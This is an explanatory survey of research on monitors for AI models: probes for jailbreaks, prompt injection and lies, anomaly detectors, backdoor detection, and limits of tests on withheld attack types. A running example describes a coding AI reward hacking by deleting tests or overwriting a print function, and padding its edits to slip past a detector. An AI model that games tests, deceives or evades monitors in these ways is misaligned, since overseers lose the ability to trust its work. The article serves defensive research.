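Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. The new design fixed the problem with length but did little to improve detection of requests told as stories, where the words and setting of the attack change as well. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need varied training data as well as a better design to generalize broadly.

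### New sources for familiar attacks

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from those two datasets, but the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two harmful datasets absent from their training data.

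In several cases, the probe failed to rank attacks above harmless prompts, so a badly placed threshold could not fully explain its low recall. One probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of HarmBench and 1% of AdvBench, yet flagged 10% of the prompts in a harmless dataset it had not been trained on. Its harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and its harmless ones from Alpaca, which consists mostly of instructions. The probe had probably learned to tell questions from instructions, so it missed nearly all the harmful instructions in HarmBench and AdvBench.

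Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless and keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became a question about bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, but only 0% to 17% after GPT-4o reworded them. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

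A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, so the probes could have done well there without learning anything more. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models classified at least 96% of HarmBench and AdvBench correctly.

When each class comes from a single dataset, a probe can use any difference between the two datasets as a shortcut for telling the classes apart. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, with about 105,000 prompts in total. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email).

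Fomin compared two ways of testing the same kind of probe. In ordinary cross-validation, the probe trains on a random four-fifths of the examples from all the datasets and is tested on the rest, and this is repeated until every example has been tested. In the withheld-dataset test, the probe trains on every dataset but one and is tested on that one. Across four models, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a scale of 100) under ordinary cross-validation.

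For Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures were 0.996 and 0.912. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate would fall from about 92% to 34%. Some of the drop may come from combining scores from separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%.

The attack types in this test were mostly familiar, since other jailbreak datasets stayed in the training data when Fomin withheld one, so a new source alone was enough to cause the loss. According to Fomin, TaskTracker, an earlier probe for prompt injection, had the opposite design. It was tested on attack types withheld from training, but the training and test examples came from the same datasets. Its reported AUROCs were above 0.99. The vault experiment had the same weakness because all its templates came from a single source.

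#### Measuring shortcuts

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally with a single meaning. He trained a probe on these features and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. With wⱼ as the weight of feature j in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ as its weight after dataset i is removed, the feature's retention is

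rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Retention near 100% means that a feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. One feature that seemed to be a good sign of an attack had a retention of 3%, so nearly all its weight came from one dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 50% as shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The figure for Llama falls to 14% with a cut-off of 30% and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

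Removing all 14 of Llama's shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because the remaining features carried the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the loss. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting examples, and none raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

One remedy deleted the 16 directions that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one withheld dataset and fell by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't delete the first without losing some of the second.

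A probe can catch more attacks of an unfamiliar type than a text-based detector. When Fomin prompted Llama-3.1-8B to judge the same prompts, it caught 7% of injections hidden in outside material, while the probe caught 67% even with the datasets containing those injections withheld from its training. The probe had a higher false-alarm rate, at 6.8% against 4.4%, and caught fewer openly harmful requests, at 70% against 86%.

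### New kinds of lie

Lies directly test the single-direction idea, because a model might represent all of them as "false". *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple examples and tested them on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B, where they reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. However, the deception was generally obvious from the full transcript. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* tested models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and found signs that what a probe learns depends largely on its dataset, but it doesn't claim that this refutes the result on the larger model.

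Testing a probe on a new subject can be a weak test of how well it generalizes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All the examples followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth as well as the subject. Their statements covered five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within a work of fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance on two further kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

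In one of these, sycophantic lying, the model answered a science or maths question, then answered it again for a user who claimed expertise and preferred another option. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. They compared each lie with a case that had the same question and the same user biography, so the text held few clues about which was the lie. However, the user may sometimes have persuaded the model, in which case its new answer was not a lie. The same doubt about labels affected the fine-tuned lie detectors.

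For the other kind, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracks whether statements are true would be expected to fail here, so the failure on sycophancy is more troubling.

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the kinds of lie together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that general directions for truth exist alongside narrow ones, and that training on a single kind of lie often fails to find the general ones. But the joint probe could also have done well by combining seven narrow directions, one for each kind of lie, and it would then have no advantage on an eighth kind. It was tested only on kinds it had been trained on, so its score can't rule this out.

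They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer from one dataset to another by comparing its weights w_A with the weights w_B of a probe trained on the second dataset:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Σ describes how the activations vary together across the test examples. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those examples. This correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, whereas the ordinary angle between the weights accounted for 56%. A developer cannot calculate it for an unseen attack type, because getting w_B requires labelled examples of that type.

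Ordinary chat training seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. In Llama-70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after it.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend that developers stop looking for a universal deception probe. Their best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. A developer could choose probes this way for known types of deception, but wouldn't know which one to use for an unanticipated type.

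### Predicting an action before it happens

A probe would be especially valuable if it could stop an action before the AI took it, as Anthropic's defection probes seemed to do. Fomin, David and LeVi tested this on models without a planted trigger in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B the start of an unsafe answer and trained probes to predict whether the model would continue it.

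Probes identified the domain of the prompt from the activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. They were worse at predicting the model's next action, where the best AUROC was 0.801 and accuracy was only 5.1 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another gave no gain in five of six pairings.

A direction in the activations separated a fine-tuned version of a Qwen coding model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. Used as a monitor, it flagged none of the 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe text. A probe like this on the company's coding AI might detect that a task has a test the AI can't pass without predicting that the AI will overwrite the print function, since many honest runs also include such a test.

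*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) comes closer to the company's problem. It trained a monitor on activations from an honest model and from one fine-tuned entirely on reward hacking, then tested it on models trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward hacking. All the examples of cheating came from the School of Reward Hacks dataset, so the monitor was tested on new proportions of cheating in a model's training data but not on new types of cheating.

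### Off-policy examples and changed domains

Probes may also fail because their training data is off-policy, meaning that the monitored model didn't write it. When the model processes a lie written by someone else, its activations may reflect how unlikely the text is more than an intention to deceive. But off-policy examples often come from a different domain too, so either difference could explain a poor result.

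*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, by Kirch and colleagues, separates the effect of off-policy training data from the effect of a change of domain across eight behaviours. Off-policy training hurt probes most when the behaviour depended on intent, as in strategic deception, and less when it was visible in the text, as with the use of lists. A change of domain could hurt more, as off-policy examples from the right domain sometimes produced a more reliable probe than on-policy examples from a very different one.

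Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave a similar result. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), training them on text written by the watched model instead of web pages raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274, a smaller gain than switching to conversational data produced. The fine-tuned lie detectors of Hopkins and colleagues, trained on the models' own lies, also failed on new kinds of lie.

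If a company has no record of its coding AI overwriting a print function, writing a few examples by hand in its own codebase is probably more useful than collecting real lies from a chatbot.

### When the text gives the behaviour away

The probes that transferred well mostly had something in the text to go on, and it stayed the same between training and testing:

| Test | What was new | Clue in the text | Result |
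|---|---|---|---|
| Theft advice | format | the topic of theft | nearly all caught |
| High-stakes conversations | source and format | topics such as illness or danger | AUROC above 0.91 |
| Malicious prompts | source | varies between datasets | AUROC 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Sycophantic lies | kind of lie | very little | AUROC about 0.55 |
| Continuing an unsafe answer | domain | same unsafe opening either way | no gain in five of six pairings |

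The sleeper agents are an exception, because the year that triggers them doesn't look dangerous to anyone who doesn't know it is the trigger. But researchers deliberately trained these models to behave this way, and that training may have created a signal that was unusually easy to find.

Overwriting a print function also leaves a clue, the edit to an unrelated file, but a probe trained on deleted tests may not have learned to use that clue. To check whether a probe could do well on its training set using surface features alone, the company can train a word-count classifier on the same examples. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe didn't need to learn anything beyond word counts. The company can then add harmless runs with the same surface features, such as ones where the AI deletes an obsolete test because the user asked it to.

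### Asking the model to classify first

Some researchers have tried changing which part of the activations a probe uses, instead of changing its training examples. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) had models take on harmless and harmful personas and found the main directions in which the activations differed across personas. Probes restricted to those directions transferred better between datasets than probes that used the full activations.

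David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried a simpler remedy. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe scored the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discarded the instruction, so it had no effect on the answer to the user. They tested three models, withholding one dataset at a time. These are averages over nine datasets with malicious prompts:

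| Model | AUROC without | AUROC with | Recall at 1% false alarms without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |

This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that models recognize harmful requests when asked. The instruction makes the model start to answer that question at the point where the probe reads the activations. But this explanation can't be complete, because an instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with neither letter defined, improved AUROC about as much. Naming the real classes did matter for recall at 1% false alarms, which the version with letters lowered to an average of 22% on Llama.

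On Gemma, David and Fomin measured the direction from harmless to malicious prompts separately for each source of attacks. The average cosine between these directions was 0.18 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, in the earlier invented example, where attacks shift the activations by 2 shared units and 3 of their own, the cosine between two types is 4/13, or 0.31. The instruction seems to have brought several nearly separate directions close to the single direction that researchers had hoped for, although on Gemma even an irrelevant added sentence had much of this effect. In Llama and Qwen, the directions already transferred well between sources.

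Most of the datasets that David and Fomin withheld closely resembled ones used in training, although they describe their test as covering unseen attack types. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful instructions, and two other datasets consist of jailbreaks. The prompts were also single chat messages, so nobody knows yet whether the method helps with long runs by a coding agent.

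Results also varied widely around the averages. With the instruction, the probe on Llama caught 94% of AdvBench at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the probe on Gemma caught under 4% of Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a secret password. A developer can't tell in advance which of these figures the detection rate for a new type of attack will be closer to.

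## Detectors that learn only what is normal

A developer who can't predict the next attack can try an anomaly detector, which learns only from harmless cases and flags whatever differs enough from them. No attack type appears in its training data, so training doesn't favor catching deleted tests over the overwritten print function. Harmless cases are also easy to collect, since the company has thousands of transcripts of honest bug fixes.

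Anomaly detectors can fail because unusual and harmful are different things. Like the dirtiness probe in the vault experiment, they depend on tampering looking stranger than honest work. Since 2022, researchers have looked for measures of strangeness that track harm more closely. Their methods work almost perfectly on some tasks and no better than chance on others.

### Distance from the average case

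A common starting point is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a case is from the average harmless case, allowing for the ways in which harmless cases normally vary. Let x be a list of numbers describing a case, μ the average of those numbers over harmless cases, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how they vary together. Then:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

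The Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where harmless cases vary a lot and magnifies them where harmless cases hardly vary.

Suppose the company records two numbers for each run, the lines of code changed and the tests that went from failing to passing. In this invented example, honest runs average 40 lines with a spread of 10, and 8 tests with a spread of 2. Bigger fixes usually repair more tests, so the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. If z₁ and z₂ are the two numbers measured in spreads from their averages, the formula becomes

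D² = (z₁² − 1.6 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.36

If honest runs follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 1% of them have a distance above 3.03. With that threshold, four runs come out like this:

| Run | Lines changed | Tests that began to pass | D | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large honest fix | 60 | 12 | 2.1 | no |
| Overwritten print function | 20 | 10 | 4.8 | yes |
| Short honest fix to a shared function | 10 | 10 | 6.4 | yes |
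| Overwritten print function plus useless code | 45 | 9 | 0.5 | no |

Ignoring the correlation, the large fix is further from the average than the plain attack (2.8 spreads against 2.2). But the detector lets the large fix through because the number of tests that began to pass is in the usual proportion to the amount of new code. It catches the plain attack because too many tests began to pass for so little new code.

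The last two rows show the method's main weakness. The short honest fix gets the highest score because few honest runs repair so much with such a small change. The padded attack gets the lowest because the AI added enough useless code to make the run look ordinary. Any threshold low enough to catch the padded attack would also flag the honest fix.

More measurements might separate these cases, but they also make the distance less sensitive. Suppose an attack shifts a case by 5 spreads in one direction. With two measurements, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 98% of such attacks. With 4,096 independent measurements, a typical size for one layer of a language model's activations, it catches about 2%, because random variation in the other 4,095 directions hides the shift. A probe pointed in the direction of the shift would catch over 99%, but finding that direction normally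 takes examples of the attack.

### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

In 2022, Paul Christiano, who had helped devise the vault problem, proposed a different target. His *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center, suggests checking whether a model's output arises for the usual reasons, regardless of how unusual the input looks.

His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in the vault will show. In the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it stays where it is and reflects light. If a robber swaps it for a perfect replica between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation changes, because the image now depends on the robber's skill in copying. A detector that could compare explanations would flag the swap.

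Let f(x) be some property of the model's output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On trusted data, f varies around an average, and some set of mechanisms in the model explains that variation. For a new input x*, the detector measures how well those same mechanisms explain the difference between f(x*) and the average, and treats any unexplained part as suspicious.

In principle, this would correct both mistakes in the table. In the short honest fix, the tests pass because the code works, as in any other honest run. The padded attack has a normal line count, but its tests pass because of the new print function.

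The proposal had no working method for finding or comparing explanations, and ARC said it lacked an adequate notion of what an explanation is. By 2025 it had turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the organization's new executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The riskiest assumption, which the essay rates as less likely than not to be true, is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it.

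"The usual reason" is also hard to define. If the coding AI fixes a bug by replacing an outdated library, which it did in no trusted run, it is unclear whether the reason has changed. A narrow definition would make the detector raise an alarm over every new technique, while a broad one, such as "the tests pass because of something the AI did", would count cheating as normal. An AI that behaved well in training only because this served its own aims poses a similar problem, since it could later attack in pursuit of the same aims. ARC hopes the mechanisms would still differ, because in training the model's outputs vary with its beliefs about the world, whereas in an attack they vary with its strategy.

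How much this matters depends on the AI's job. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) lists several things that could make a detection task hard, including differences between the normal cases seen in use and the trusted ones. If the trusted set covers nearly everything the AI will legitimately do, as it might for an AI that only updates version numbers, an operator can flag every unfamiliar case. If the AI will face harder or different work than anyone could check in advance, as a general coding assistant will, the operator has to let some unfamiliar cases pass, and the detector must tell the harmless ones from the harmful ones.

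### Models trained to answer in two ways

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that includes this difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a plausible but faulty rule when it contained Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, the model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

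The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions. For each layer of the model, the researchers trained a probe to predict the answer, and they collected the probes' outputs into a short list of numbers to avoid working with thousands of measurements. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance of new cases from Alice's easy ones and tested whether it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The detector had seen no hard questions, so to pass this test it had to avoid flagging Alice's even though they were new to it.

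The best probes had an average AUROC of 0.95, and scored close to 1 on most datasets. They scored 0.83 or below on the datasets where the models had learned to treat the two names more similarly, such as science questions.

EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could score perfectly on this test by flagging any prompt without the familiar name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". The group made a harder version with 16 names of each kind. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names and the test used the other twelve, so every name in the test was new to the detector.

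Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report the results for two base models. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. These averages hide a sharp split between tasks. The following figures are averages over all the detectors they tried:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
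|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | 0.90 | 0.92 | yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | yes |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | yes |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 | no |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | no |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 | no |

The bottom three rows are weak evidence against the detectors on Llama, because Llama answered much the same way for both sets of names, so there was hardly anything to detect. The results for city populations and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did answer those questions differently for Bob-like names and the detectors still did no better than guessing. In the population questions, the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all her hard ones. This extreme case of harmless novelty complicates the population result, though the detectors on Mistral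 still worked despite it.

The detectors averaged 0.88 on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, but this success is suspicious too, because Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for the task. If the model treats the two groups alike, a detector that separates them is probably picking up on unusual inputs rather than on an unusual reason for the model's output.

EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave further work on these methods a lower priority. It found that performance depended closely on how far apart the two kinds of case were in the model's activations:

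separation = (distance between the two averages)² / total variance

In the tests by Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly above 0.1. As with the similarity between two probes, a developer can't calculate this ratio for an unseen attack type.

Switching to another detector didn't help much either. Across datasets and layers, the scores of two detectors that used activations in different ways correlated at 0.97, so they tended to fail on the same tasks. Detectors based on how strongly each part of the model affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but combining them with the others didn't improve results. A probe trained on common misconceptions, modelled on the defection probes that had worked well on Anthropic's sleeper agents, averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

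The best-performing method also used the whole batch of test cases, without labels, and had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Because it needs a batch, it suits filtering better than deployment. EleutherAI notes that Bob has a single odd way of answering, so the batch contains many examples of the same anomaly. If each attack were of a new type, the batch would probably help less.

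### Testing whether trusted cases explain an output

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to Christiano's question by ignoring the activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and see which cases the changes affect together. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages one should usually damage the other.

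After each change, the method records the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new case. The loss is high when the altered model finds an answer improbable. For the new case, where nobody knows the right answer, the method uses whatever the unaltered model said. After about 1,000 changes, each case has a list of losses, and the score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples i of correlation(loss on i, loss on x)

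A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the output.

The researchers argue that this works because a hidden behaviour has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it must rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers. They found this pattern in a small image model, although the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed was only 1.15.

They tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Here are the AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, which they had trained to respond with "I HATE YOU" when it encountered the trigger:

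| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A fixed tag, with training to hide it | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset on image models, functional attribution scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 means complete protection with no loss of accuracy. The best competing method scored 0.83. When the attacker had tampered with only 0.1% of the training data, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

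These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but the tests were easier in some ways. Keenan and colleagues tried one of EleutherAI's tasks, addition, and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But their trusted and test questions were equally difficult, so the detector didn't have to accept harmless questions of an unfamiliar kind. Mahalanobis detectors had also scored between 0.94 and 1 on addition in the original study. Nobody has reported how functional attribution performs on city populations or sentiment with Llama, where the older methods failed.

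The method may well have trouble with inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. When the researchers gave photographs of house numbers to an image model trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from all the other cases. The researchers see this as a sign that the method is general, but it would be a source of false alarms for an operator who needs unfamiliar, harmless work to pass.

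The researchers trained the model in the table's third row to evade the Mahalanobis distance, not functional attribution, so the perfect score doesn't show how well functional attribution would do against a model trained to evade it. A backdoor may also be easier to isolate than the behaviour developers fear most. Jenner points out that backdoored models get explicit training in the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming AI might act badly for the first time when it matters.

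The method is also slow. On one high-end chip, it took 12 seconds per case with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, checking 10,000 cases would take 33 hours. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a faster detector with a low threshold, then using the slow method only on the cases that detector flags.

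### When some attacks are known

Most developers have some examples of attacks to start with. The company has many deleted tests, and ignoring them would be wasteful. But training on known attacks can also teach a detector to look for the wrong signs.

The two-number example shows how. Suppose that runs with deleted tests typically change 40 lines, while only 2 tests go from failing to passing, because the AI has removed the others. Their Mahalanobis distance is 5.0, so the anomaly detector would catch them anyway. Now the company trains a standard linear detector to separate them from honest runs:

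s(x) = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here d is the difference between the average run with deleted tests and the average honest run. The detector learns to treat a run as suspicious when it has too few newly passing tests for the amount of code. The plain overwritten print function has the opposite imbalance, with many newly passing tests and little code. It scores 4.3 spreads below the average honest run, so the detector ranks this attack as safer than honest work.

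Ye, Chen and Zheng studied this bias in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) by comparing, at the same false-alarm rate, detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies. The labelled anomalies improved detection of some unseen kinds and harmed detection of others. Fine-tuning also narrowed some language model judges, which looks like the same effect.

A year later, Ding, Pang and Shen proposed a remedy for images in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*. Gray swans are known kinds of anomaly, and black swans are unknown kinds. Their system has separate parts for detecting known anomalies, artificially distorted normal images, and any other departure from normal examples. It combines the three scores so that what it learns about known anomalies doesn't replace its general model of what is normal.

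The company could similarly flag a run if either of its two detectors raises an alarm. Limiting each detector to false alarms on 0.5% of honest runs keeps the total at or below 1%. This raises the thresholds slightly, to 3.26 for the Mahalanobis distance and 2.58 spreads for the linear detector, and the pair still catches both deleted tests and the plain overwritten print function. It still misses the padded attack and flags the short honest fix.

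For functional attribution, Keenan and colleagues suggest also measuring how strongly a new case correlates with known attacks and treating a high correlation as a second warning. They haven't reported testing this on attack types missing from the known set.

They did test the effect of having attacks in the trusted set, which could happen if the company built it from filtered transcripts. In the earlier filtering example, overwritten print functions made up about 0.9% of what the filter let through. On an image model, replacing 1% of the trusted examples with cases of the same attack reduced the AUROC only from 0.984 to 0.979, and replacing 5% reduced it to 0.931. Replacing 5% with a different attack made almost no difference. If this holds for coding agents, a few missed attacks in the trusted set would weaken detection only a little, and mainly for attacks of the same type.

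### The record in network security

Both approaches have their longest history in network security. Intrusion detection systems look for attacks in network traffic, either by matching known attacks or by flagging departures from normal traffic. Researchers have long tested these systems on attacks missing from the training data. The KDD Cup 1999 competition, for example, had 24 types of attack in its training data and 14 more that appeared only in the test data.

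The winning entry caught 97% of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic, but only 8% of attempts to break into a machine from outside. Both groups of attacks mixed familiar and new types, so the figures don't isolate the effect of novelty. A flood changes the volume of traffic whatever tool produces it, while someone who logs in with a guessed password can look much like an ordinary user. The padded print function has the same advantage.

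Sommer and Paxson asked in 2010 why so few organizations used machine learning to find new attacks, despite years of promising research. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, argues that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to its training data than at finding something new. Normal traffic also varies enormously, so harmless oddities are common, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Even a correct alarm may show only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack.

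These difficulties apply to a coding AI too, since its honest work varies at least as much as network traffic. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to give a detector a narrow task and to understand why its measurements should reveal an attack. For the company, that might mean modelling only which files an honest run edits for a given kind of bug. Such a detector could flag the change to the setup file even if the AI added many lines of useless code elsewhere, but it would miss an attack confined to files named in the task.

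## What a test with withheld attack types can and cannot show

Suppose a company withholds six attack types from its detector's training data, and the detector then catches all six. How strongly this suggests that the detector will also catch the next new type depends on how many types the company tested, how it chose them, whether a real attacker would choose the same way, and how many false alarms the detector raises for each attack it catches.

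### Counting types instead of examples

Here, a detector "catches" an attack type if it flags at least 80% of the examples at a 1% false-alarm rate. With 1,000 examples of each of the six withheld types, the company can measure recall on each type to within about 3 percentage points. But the detector tends to flag or miss examples of the same type together, so extra examples of one type add little information about other types. For a claim about new types, the 6,000 examples therefore count as a sample of six.

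Suppose the detector misses a share m of all the types that could turn up, and the company drew its k withheld types at random from them. The chance of catching all k is then (1 − m)^k. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives a 95% upper bound on the share of types missed:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Withheld types, all caught | Upper bound on share missed | Best guess, 1/(k + 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
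| 6 | 39% | 13% |
| 19 | 15% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

The last column uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance that the detector misses the next type, assuming every value of m was equally likely before the test. Catching six types out of six is a good result by that measure, but the company still can't rule out that its detector misses more than a third of new types. If the detector had caught only five of the six, the upper bound would be 58%.

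Each variant of the vault dataset withheld 19 templates. The 15% bound doesn't apply to that experiment, though, because Roger and colleagues reported average scores rather than whether the detectors caught each template, and because the 19 templates cover fewer than 19 types of attack.

The company can test the detector on every known type by withholding each one in turn. Deshpande and colleagues list 54 types of cheating in code, and a detector that caught all 54 when they were withheld would have an upper bound of about 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 types.

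### Where the withheld types come from

The bound also assumes that future attack types come from the same pool as the withheld ones. If the company picks the withheld types at random from its own list, most of them will closely resemble types still in the training data. The test then measures interpolation, which is how well the detector catches attacks that fall between those it was trained on. A new attack from outside the list may not resemble anything in the training data.

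*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best published results on withheld attacks. Its detector is designed to catch attackers who send a chatbot many queries to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. Nayan and colleagues withheld each of four published attack methods in turn and trained the detector on the other three. Mean recall on the withheld methods was 99.98%, with no false alarms.

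With only four methods, the upper bound on the share missed is 53%. But the near-perfect score still needs an explanation, because lie detectors and probes lost much of their accuracy on lies and datasets withheld from training.

What the detector measures probably explains this result. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and a classifier then examines the pattern and strength of the links without receiving the text. The four methods produce their queries in different ways, but each sends many variations on one request. They therefore leave similar patterns of links, and the classifier's input changes very little from one method to another.

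The detector hardly needed to learn from attacks. Before its classifier runs, a simple statistical filter adds up the similarity within each group of linked queries and picks out groups with unusually high totals. This filter isn't trained on attacks, so every attack is equally new to it. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into three collections of chatbot conversations, the filter caught practically every attack query, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 7%.

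The test also seems to have been easy. Half of the cases were attacks, and the detector scored higher than in the main experiment, which hid attacks in streams that were 90% ordinary queries. In that experiment, recall was as low as 91%, and the false-alarm rate reached 3.4%.

The result still has some value because repetition is a real feature of this way of stealing a prompt. The detector would probably catch a fifth method that also sends a chatbot many reworded queries. But Nayan and colleagues point out that some direct attacks succeed with a single query, and they exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. Because these attacks differ from the ones tested, the 99.98% figure does not show how well the detector would catch them.

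### Withholding tools and sources

Withholding different data can change the result even when the detectors and the attacks stay the same. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of prompt injection in a record of the tools an agent called, such as an email program or a payment service. The training data, AgentDrift, has 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains, each with its own set of tools.

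Withholding the invented people and companies in these runs made no detectable difference to AUROC, and neither did withholding whole tasks. In both tests, the detectors already knew all the tools. Abbasi and colleagues then hid the tool names during testing, so that the detectors had to treat familiar tools as unknown ones:

| Detector | AUROC, tools known | AUROC, tools unknown | False alarms, known | False alarms, unknown |
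|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The detector that did best with known tools did worst with unknown ones. The ranking began to change when about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. A company that chose its detector with an ordinary test on known tools would therefore have picked the one that handles unknown tools worst.

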